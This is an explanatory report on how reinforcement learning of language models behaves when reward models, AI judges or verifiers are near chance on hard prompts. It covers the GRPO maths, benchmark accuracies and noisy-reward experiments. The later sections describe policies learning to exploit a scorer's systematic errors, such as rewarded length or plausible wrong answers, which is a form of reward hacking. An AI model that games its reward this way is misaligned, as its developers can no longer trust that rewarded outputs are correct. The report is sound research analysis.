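# What reinforcement learning teaches a language model when the reward is barely better than chance on hard prompts

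## How a policy learns from a reward, and what near-chance accuracy means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text. In this setting, the language model is called the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from that distribution during training, and the *reward* is its numerical score.

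Training needs far more rollouts than people could read, so a program or another model usually computes the reward. These scorers make more mistakes on hard prompts, where the policy has a low *solve rate* (the share of its rollouts that are correct). On those prompts, a scorer may pick the better of two answers only slightly more than half the time. What the policy learns from such a scorer depends on how training uses the scores to update the model.

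### One training step

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) divide a training step into four parts. The trainer takes a prompt x and samples a group of G rollouts, y₁ to y_G, from the current policy. A scorer gives each rollout a reward r. The trainer then compares each reward with the others in its group and adjusts the model's weights.

The comparison is what distinguishes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular with its R1 reasoning model. For rollout i it computes an *advantage*:

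$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the distance of the reward from the group's average. The denominator is the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The update to the weights θ is then

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

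where η sets the step size and the gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make response yᵢ more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way. A negative one moves them the opposite way.

Suppose a checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the others, and accepts two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58, so the two accepted responses become more likely and the other six less likely. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because the update has no information about correctness other than the checker's reward. This is why Gupta and Joshi (2026) remark in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

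If every rollout in a group receives the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With a perfect checker, this happens whenever the policy fails all its attempts, as it often will on a very hard prompt. An imperfect checker may accept one or two of the eight answers, and the update then pushes the policy towards those and away from the rest, even though all eight are wrong.

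### Where the score comes from

Three kinds of scorer are in common use. A *reward model* is a language model with a modified output: it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a person or a program has marked one as the better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, follow the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores to the probability that response 1 is the preferred one:

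$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula, so a score of 4.5 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or choose between two. Unlike a standard reward model, it can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its verdict may change when the two responses swap places.

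Rule-based checkers score answers without using a model as a judge. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; for code, it runs the submission against a set of tests. Training on checks of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checkers are often too strict. One that matches text may reject "1/2" where the key has "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but that they recognize only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35 to 58% on general science questions. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error, because a wrong program can pass every test in the suite.

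In this report, a *verifier* is any program or model that marks a response only as right or wrong, whether it uses rules or a neural network.

### Accuracy, error rates and Youden's J

For reward models the standard measure is *pairwise accuracy*. The evaluator collects prompts, each with a better response y_c and a worse one y_r, and counts how often the better one gets the higher score:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[ R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r) \right]$$

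Chance is 50%. The measure remains in everyday use; *RightDiff* (2026), which trains a newer kind of reward model, reports its results this way.

A verifier calls for two numbers. Its *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. *Youden's J*, a statistic from 1950, combines them:

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

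J is the rate at which a verifier passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong answer is as likely to pass as a right one, and below 0 it is more likely to pass. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for three scorers on mathematics, which are enough to calculate J for each.

| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
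|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, on the MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two have similar values of J, but one errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and the other almost entirely by rejecting correct ones.

Pairwise accuracy and J are two readings of the same thing when the scorer is a verifier. Take one right and one wrong answer to a prompt, and let the verifier mark each with 1 or 0. If the marks differ, the answer marked 1 wins; if they agree, a coin decides. Write D for the right answer's mark minus the wrong answer's mark, so that D is 1, 0 or −1. The chance of choosing correctly is 1 in the first case, ½ in the second and 0 in the third, which is (1 + D)/2 every time. The average of D is the acceptance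 rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, and that is J. Hence

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{J}{2}$$

A verifier that picks the right answer 55% of the time therefore has J = 0.10. At 60% accuracy, J is 0.20, and at 75% it is only 0.50.

The effect of J = 0.10 within a training group depends heavily on the solve rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If four of eight rollouts are right, it accepts on average 2.2 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones. On a hard prompt with one right rollout in eight, it accepts on average 0.55 right answers and 3.15 wrong ones, so about 85% of the rewarded responses are wrong. The single right rollout scores above its group's average in about 55% of groups and below it in about 44% (in the rest, all eight get the same reward). The reward still favours the right answer on average, but this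 only shows over many groups.

The conversion from accuracy to J holds exactly for verifiers but only approximately for reward models. A reward model returns graded scores, and GRPO uses their sizes, while pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. Suppose one reward model orders its easy pairs correctly by a wide margin and misorders its hard pairs by a narrow one, while another orders the same easy pairs correctly by a narrow margin and misorders the same hard pairs by a wide one. The two have the same accuracy but would move a policy differently. For each reward model, the value of J given below is therefore that of a verifier with the same accuracy.

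### Where scorers come close to chance

A test that resembles training compares several answers by the same model to the same question. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a test, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. For the Correctness part of PPE, the researchers took questions with checkable answers from five existing benchmarks and had each of four language models answer its questions 32 times. They threw out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, along with most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. From each remaining set of answers they drew five pairs, each with one right answer and one wrong. The remaining sets are close to the groups GRPO can learn from, since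 a perfect verifier gives every answer the same reward when a group's answers are all right or all wrong.

The best reward model in their 2024 comparison, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%. It scored 79% on competition mathematics but only 59% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Every other reward model and AI judge in the comparison scored between 53% and 63% on GPQA.

Malik and colleagues, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, ran reward models of their own through the same test in June 2025. Nine that they considered sound, and well matched to the policy they meant to train, scored between 57.5 and 61.6%, equivalent to a J of 0.15 to 0.23. On the original RewardBench, an older and easier benchmark, the same nine scored 76 to 86%. The team had also made three bad reward models on purpose, by training on data with flipped preferences, and the best of these got 54.5% on PPE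 Correctness. So on hard comparisons only three points separated the weakest of the sound models from the best of the sabotaged ones. (How these reward models fared when the team trained policies with them is a matter for the discussion of benchmark accuracy below.)

Two other benchmarks from 2024 show why scores can be so low, though the systems they tested are now old. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style gave few clues about which was better. Five leading reward models scored 59 to 64% overall, and four of the five scored exactly 50% on coding. GPT-4o as a judge scored 56.6% with an elaborate prompt and 50.9% with a plain one.

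The judges' scores look worse than they are because Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right both times in about 25% of cases, so the 50% that the paper treats as random guessing is too high a baseline for judges. It is the correct baseline for reward models, which score each response separately and so are unaffected by order.

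JudgeBench also links the difficulty of judging to the difficulty of answering. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying problems when asked directly, close to its 56.6% accuracy as a judge, and three other models showed a similar match overall. The match was looser within subjects: GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75% against 59%) and judged code worse than it wrote it (60% against 74%). Tan and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of pairs. Claude judged GPT-4o's pairs with 64.3% accuracy, but its own with only 44.8%. Whether accuracy is near chance therefore depends on the combination of scorer, prompt and answering model, and scoring a policy with a close copy of itself is an unfavourable case. Models trained to reason at length before answering did far better, with OpenAI's o3-mini reaching 80.9% at its highest effort setting, so judges are not inherently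 limited to accuracy near 50%.

Style is the other cause. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote each right and each wrong answer in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. In the hard part of the benchmark, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% when style favoured the right answer, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% on the hard part. It scored 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% on hard coding pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. An accuracy of 28.4% is equivalent to J = −0.43, a strong signal in favour of wrong answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such biases, also interprets the benchmark as showing that a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy pairs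 and badly on the hard ones.

An example from RM-Bench shows both causes. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead. A correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, ending with a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. If these three answers were a GRPO group, their advantages would be −0.65 for the correct answer, −0.76 for the short wrong one and +1.41 for the long wrong one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a gap of less than 0.2 in score would strongly reinforce the long wrong answer.

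*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds the same contrast between ordinary and hard cases in newer judges. Depending on the prompt, judges were right about 96 to 97% of the time on a classification task as a whole and 62 to 66% of the time on its ambiguous items. With the basic prompt, 359 of the 406 errors fell on the ambiguous items, which made up only about 8% of all items, as calculated from the reported rates. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on the hard items. These accuracies can't be converted to J without knowing the mix of right and wrong answers being judged. If 62% of the answers are correct, for example, a judge that accepts everything scores 62% and has J = 0.

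*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's success rates on right and on wrong items, avoids that problem and equals ½ + J/2. Gupta and Joshi cite it for RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark in which judges decide whether a response meets a stated criterion. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, or J = 0.11 to 0.70. Gupta and Joshi also cite Zhou and colleagues, who studied a verifier that works without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger. At 17%, J cannot exceed 0.17 even if every right answer passes.

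Results are no better where no answer key exists. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares scorers with scientists' ratings of AI-written research hypotheses. The three AI judges it tested sometimes fell below chance, and reward models trained on such ratings settled at around 58.5 to 60%. The scientists' opinions define which hypothesis is better, so some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among people. Small differences in quality also lower accuracy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) finds that AI judges are near chance on near-ties whatever the format of the question, but when differences are clear, asking for a comparison is 10 to 15 points more accurate than asking for scores.

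Judges often score near chance on hard comparisons, but far from always. The strongest judges score well above chance on tests where earlier judges did not. Policies also improve, though, and a stronger policy's mistakes can be harder to catch.

### The same accuracy from different errors

A scorer with 55% accuracy is wrong 45% of the time, but that figure doesn't show which responses it gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between kinds of error that matter for training. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the response is correct. Every wrong answer, whatever the prompt, has the same chance of being marked correct, and each scoring is independent of the last. For example, a clerk who copies exam marks into a register and mistypes one in ten, whatever the pupil wrote, makes random errors.

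A *systematic error* depends on the prompt or response and recurs whenever that prompt or response does. For example, a marker whose answer key lists 0.5 might mark every answer of 1/2 wrong. If pupils notice and switch to decimals, the marker's error rate will fall even though the marker hasn't changed. Egashira and colleagues point out that systematic error rates can likewise change during training, as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors, while random error rates stay constant.

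Some systematic errors reward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi call such an error *exploitable* when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. For example, a marker might give full marks to any essay over three pages. Every pupil can write that much, and a few will do so before anyone has worked out the rule. If no rollout triggers an error, the policy gets no reward from it and cannot learn to exploit it.

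A reward model with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors aren't strictly random. At most, they resemble random errors if no feature of the text that the policy could learn to reproduce predicts them.

Two scorers could each be right on 55% of pairs for different reasons. The first scorer's scores track correctness weakly and are very noisy. The second consistently scores the right answer higher in 55% of pairs, and in the other 45% it always scores a longer, more confident wrong answer higher. Both get the same benchmark accuracy. Scoring each response a hundred times and averaging would reveal the first scorer's weak signal but wouldn't change the second scorer's rankings. What would a policy learn from each?

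Researchers have given four kinds of answer to how an inaccurate reward affects learning. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors mainly slow learning, since any J above zero still moves the policy towards right answers. Egashira and colleagues argue that training can teach the policy to exploit a verifier's systematic false positives, so the pattern of errors may determine the result even when the initial error rate is low. Others credit much of the improvement to the model's prior knowledge, because even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, as Gupta and Joshi recount. Razin and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, argue that accuracy alone is the wrong measure of a reward model, because the spread of its scores over the policy's own responses also affects what the policy learns.

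## The view that random errors only slow learning

If the verifier that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones makes its mistakes at random, those mistakes push the policy in different directions over many updates and mostly cancel, while the small preference for right answers keeps adding up. Rad and colleagues express this idea as an equation and conclude that, as long as J is above zero, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not its final accuracy. They call this "rate, not fate". If they are right, a developer can make up for a near-chance verifier by training for longer.

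### The advantage gap between right and wrong answers

The derivation starts with a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, so the solve rate is 1 − p. Let a be the share of right answers the verifier accepts and b the share of wrong answers it accepts, so J = a − b. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-p)\,a + p\,b = a - Jp$$

A reward that is always 0 or 1 and has mean q has standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a very large group, q and σ are the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to compute advantages. Right answers earn a on average, and wrong answers earn b, which equals a − J. Their expected advantages are therefore

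$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{a-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{b-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

and the gap between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If a verifier becomes more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike, the average reward for both rises by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the increase. Leniency then affects the update only through σ.

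*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result in a different way. Random errors leave the direction of the expected update unchanged and multiply its size by J times the ratio of the standard deviation without errors to the standard deviation with them. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J.

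### The equation for wrong answers

The next step is to find how this gap changes p. Rad and colleagues write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where raising z makes wrong answers more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Weighting each gradient by the expected advantage, and by how often the policy gives that kind of answer, yields the expected push on z:

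$$p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}]\big) = -\,p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With step size η, and with t counting training steps, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines which way the policy moves. If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer and p approaches 0. If J is zero, the expected change is zero and the policy drifts only because of random sampling. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common and p approaches 1, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. Verifiers with 51% and 49% accuracy would thus lead to opposite results, given enough training.

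The change is also zero at p = 1. If the policy never samples a right answer, training has nothing to reinforce, however good the verifier. A language model seldom gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but a right answer that turns up once in a million rollouts is too rare for an ordinary run to find. Rad and colleagues infer that this kind of training strengthens solutions the model already finds occasionally and cannot be relied on to create new ones. Learning is also slow when right answers are rare. With a perfect verifier, a prompt with a 5% solve rate improves about a twelfth as fast as one with a 50% solve rate.

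The equation divides answers only into right and wrong, but a prompt usually has several approaches of each kind. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to these approaches and find that the sign of J still determines whether right answers become more or less common. When J is positive, the most common right approach gradually displaces the other right ones, while probability spreads more evenly across the wrong ones, which slows their decline. The analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong approach at the same rate, which is true of random errors but may not be true of systematic ones.

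### A prompt with a 5% solve rate

We can apply the equation to a hard prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, using the verifier from the opening example (J = 0.10). Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. On average the verifier accepts 27.5 right answers and 427.5 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the rewarded answers are right.

| | Perfect verifier | Verifier with J = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
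| Share of rewarded answers that are right | 100% | 6% |
| Standard deviation of the reward, σ | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Advantage gap, J/σ | 4.59 | 0.20 |
| Groups of eight that produce any update | 34% | 99% |

The advantage gap is about 23 times smaller with the noisy verifier, so learning starts about 23 times slower. Rad and colleagues' simpler rule, that noisy training needs 1/J times as many steps, would give a factor of only 10 because it leaves out σ. A perfect verifier rewards only one answer in twenty here, so σ is small, and dividing by it gives each rare right answer a large advantage. The noisy verifier accepts nearly half of all answers, which puts σ close to its maximum of 0.5.

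The factor of 23 falls to 10 once the policy solves the prompt half the time. According to the equation, going from 5% to 50% takes about 15 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Reaching 99% takes about 24 times as many, and reaching 99.9% about 72 times, because false negatives slow the last stage of learning. The final accuracy matches that of training with a perfect verifier only in the limit of endless training.

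These figures assume that the group's mean and standard deviation are exact, but they aren't in a group of eight. About 66% of such groups (0.95⁸) contain no right answer. A perfect verifier produces no update from these groups, while the noisy verifier still scores some wrong answers higher than others in 99% of them. The perfect verifier's advantage is therefore smaller than the equation implies. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, its push towards right answers is about 13 times stronger than the noisy verifier's.

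The updates among wrong answers have no preferred direction, so in the theory they cancel. They still add randomness, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift, the chance changes in a small population that are unrelated to fitness. In this example, the accumulated push towards right answers takes about 80 groups to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, compared with two groups with a perfect verifier. A run that passes through its training data twice samples only two groups for each prompt, so the policy cannot get enough evidence from a single hard prompt and would have to learn from what many prompts have in common.

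### Independent errors in code and mathematics

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. Test suites supplied the true verdicts, and the team flipped them at random at chosen rates, separately for each rollout. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run, or two passes through the data. They then measured accuracy on 594 other problems using the true verdicts. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

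| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J throughout, and the gains grow with J. This is good evidence for the first half of the claim, that a positive J is enough for learning. The second half, that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, remains open, because the experiment compares runs after a fixed number of updates. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

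The theory also fits poorly when J is negative. At J = −0.1, the equation predicts that the policy will get worse about a fifteenth as fast as it improves with a perfect verifier, but the model lost almost all its ability in the time the clean run took to gain eight points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a deteriorating model writes longer responses. The training software cuts these off and gives them zero reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. Errors that depend on length are systematic, so even this controlled experiment may not have had purely random errors.

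The table has no entries with J between 0 and 0.3, but the sound reward models described earlier had the equivalent of 0.15 to 0.23 on hard comparisons. El Mansouri and colleagues tested a value in that gap. They trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and flipped the reward for each response independently. The last two columns give accuracy after training.

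| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

At J = 0.1, the two models finished 26.0 and 30.7 points below their clean runs. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the losses varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B lost 12.8 points at J = 0.7 and 27.4 at J = 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 and 0.2 points at the same two settings, so it did slightly better with more noise. Either runs differ by a point or two by chance, or this model gained so little from training that noise could not lower its score much.

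The training setup may have made these losses larger. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's accuracy by about 6 points. If it helped equally at J = 0.1, the loss there would still be some 20 points or more.

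### False positives and false negatives at the same J

Two of the verifiers in the code experiment had J = 0.3 but made opposite errors. The strict one rejected 70% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, and the policy gained 3.2 points. The lenient one accepted every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, and the policy gained 1.8 points. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to a result that, late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier has no false negatives and to 1/t if it has some. But this result favours the lenient verifier, which had no false negatives and still did worse.

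The standard deviation of the reward at the start of training, σ, explains the difference better. At a solve rate of 12.8%, the strict verifier accepts about 4% of all answers, so σ is 0.19 and the advantage gap J/σ is 1.56. The lenient verifier accepts about 74%, which gives a σ of 0.44 and a gap of 0.68. The strict verifier's rewards are rare, so each carries a large advantage, and all of them go to right answers. In groups of eight, the strict verifier still has the larger gap, but the difference is smaller. At a solve rate of 50% the two verifiers have the same σ, and above 50% the model learns faster with the lenient one.

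This may reconcile Rad and colleagues' result with an opposite one. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did when two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on GSM8K. If these models solved more than half of the problems for most of training, the equation predicts this result. On hard prompts the solve rate is far below half, so false positives should be more harmful.

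### Errors that reverse a whole group

The most reassuring results come from a different kind of noise, in which every right answer to an affected question counts as wrong and every wrong answer as right. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped (J = 0.2). According to their abstract, the model improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who report that the rewards were flipped question by question, give the MATH-500 scores more precisely as 72.02% and 75.85%. With half the questions flipped (J = 0), the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

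The same model also exceeded 70% when Lv and colleagues rewarded it only for using phrases typical of reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. It evidently needed very little information from the reward to do well on these problems, so its tolerance of flips may not extend to tasks where a model must learn more from the reward. Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning in that case.

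Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a more detailed experiment with code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and evaluated it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. With a chosen probability, they reversed all the test results for a prompt's whole group of rollouts, and they made a new random draw each time training returned to that prompt.

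Training with correct results raised the average reward from 0.487 to 0.890. Flip rates from 5% to 20% lowered the final reward by less than 0.01, a rate of 25% lowered it by 0.014, and 30% lowered it by 0.020. With only three to six runs per setting, these estimates are uncertain. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. At 40%, where J is 0.2, performance dropped clearly, and the model solved 75.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.4% in the clean runs. The share solved at least once in sixteen attempts did not fall.

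Part of the improvement may have come from the policy learning to finish its answers rather than to write correct code. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing. Responses without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and the noise never affected this penalty. Plesner and colleagues say their records do not allow them to separate the effect of finishing more answers from that of better programming.

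Flipping a whole group is gentler than flipping individual rewards. A whole-group flip turns every advantage into its negative and leaves the sizes alone. If it happens with probability f, the expected advantages are

$$(1-f)\,A + f\,(-A) = (1-2f)\,A = J A$$

so the ranking within the group survives on average, at reduced strength. Individual flips instead scramble the ranking inside each group. Plesner and colleagues compared the two at a flip rate of 10% with Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B. Flipping the results of single rollouts or single tests lowered the best reward by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Flipping whole groups, or one test for every rollout in the group, lowered it by at most 1.4. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes are rough, but the order was the same for both models.

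The difference is greatest on hard prompts. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier reverses all eight verdicts, the answers still share the same reward and the policy receives no update. Whole-group flips therefore never produce the arbitrary updates among wrong answers that dominated the 5% example. A real verifier that is near chance on a hard prompt will usually accept some of the eight and reject others. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues used independent flips, which model this more closely, and they found larger losses.

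Plesner and colleagues also tested GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which most scorers were close to chance in 2024. They trained on 250 questions and tested on 198 others. The model scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with correct rewards and 60.3% after training with 30% whole-group flips. This is encouraging, but each setting was run only once, and correct rewards added only six points, so any harm from noise would be hard to see.

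### Whether more training closes the gap

The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged also depends on how the developer trains the model. Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting distribution, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments. In their analysis, any β above zero makes p settle where the push from the reward balances the pull back to the start, instead of going all the way to 0 or 1. A smaller J weakens the push from the reward, so p settles closer to its starting value.

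El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the solve rate at this balance is strictly lower with random errors than without them. Leaving out a small constant that they add for numerical stability, their formula for the final solve rate s* is

$$\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(s^*)}$$

where s₀ is the solve rate before training and σ(s*) is the reward's standard deviation at the balance. For the prompt that starts at 5%, with J = 0.10 and β = 0.1, the solve rate settles at about 28%, and further training does not raise it. A perfect verifier would bring it to practically 100%. With β = 0.01, however, the noisy verifier would also bring it to practically 100%. So the proof guarantees a loss, but whether the loss matters depends on how large β is compared with J.

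*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether computing power can make up for a noisy verifier. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns, and the gap in accuracy persisted. This contradicts Rad and colleagues' suggestion that more rollouts speed up progress towards the same result. It is weaker evidence against the equation, which concerns the number of training steps. Larger groups make each update less random but do little to strengthen a noisy verifier's average push. In the 5% example they would widen the relative gap, from a factor of 13 in groups of eight towards 23 in very large ones, because fewer groups would contain no right answer for the perfect verifier to reward.

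More training steps can also make the policy worse when the errors come from a real judge. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak of the clean runs. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge. According to the equation, random errors with a fixed, positive J should slow learning but cannot make accuracy start to fall partway through training.

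## The view that training teaches the reward's systematic errors

Suppose a policy gives five different answers to a prompt, each 20% of the time, and only one is right. If training runs to its limit, with very large groups and no KL penalty, the final solve rate depends on which answers the scorer gets wrong, and pairwise accuracy predicts it poorly.

| How the scorer treats the five answers | Pairwise accuracy | Final solve rate |
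|---|---|---|
| Random errors, J = 0 | 50% | 20% on average |
| Fixed scores unrelated to correctness | 50% on average | 100% on a fifth of prompts, 0% on the rest |
| Two wrong answers always above the right one, two below | 50% | 0% |
| One wrong answer always above the right one, three below | 75% | 0% |

With random errors at J = 0, the policy only drifts by chance, so its expected solve rate stays at 20%.

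With fixed scores, the highest-scoring answer never falls below its group's average, so training keeps making it more likely until the policy stops giving the other four. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the right answer has the highest score on one prompt in five. The policy ends up always answering those prompts correctly and the rest incorrectly, and a second run would end the same way.

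In the last two rows, the scorer consistently scores a plausible mistake above the right answer. It can rank the right answer above the other three wrong ones and still bring the solve rate to zero, because in the limit training leaves only the highest-scoring answer.

The solve rate may rise before it falls. Suppose five answers are equally common at first, and the plausible mistake scores 1.0, the right answer 0.8 and the other three 0.2 each. The average is 0.48, so the right answer starts with an advantage of +0.92 (its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation) and becomes more common. As the three weak answers disappear, the average climbs past 0.8 and the right answer's advantage turns negative. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the true reward when they trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge.

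A verifier that only accepts or rejects can also stop progress halfway. Suppose it always accepts the right answer and one of four equally likely wrong answers. Its false positive rate then starts at 25% and J at 0.75. Training removes the three rejected answers but does not favor either accepted one, so the solve rate settles at 50% on average. By then the verifier accepts every wrong answer the policy still gives, so J has fallen to 0. Rad and colleagues' equation does not cover this case because it treats J as constant.

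### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

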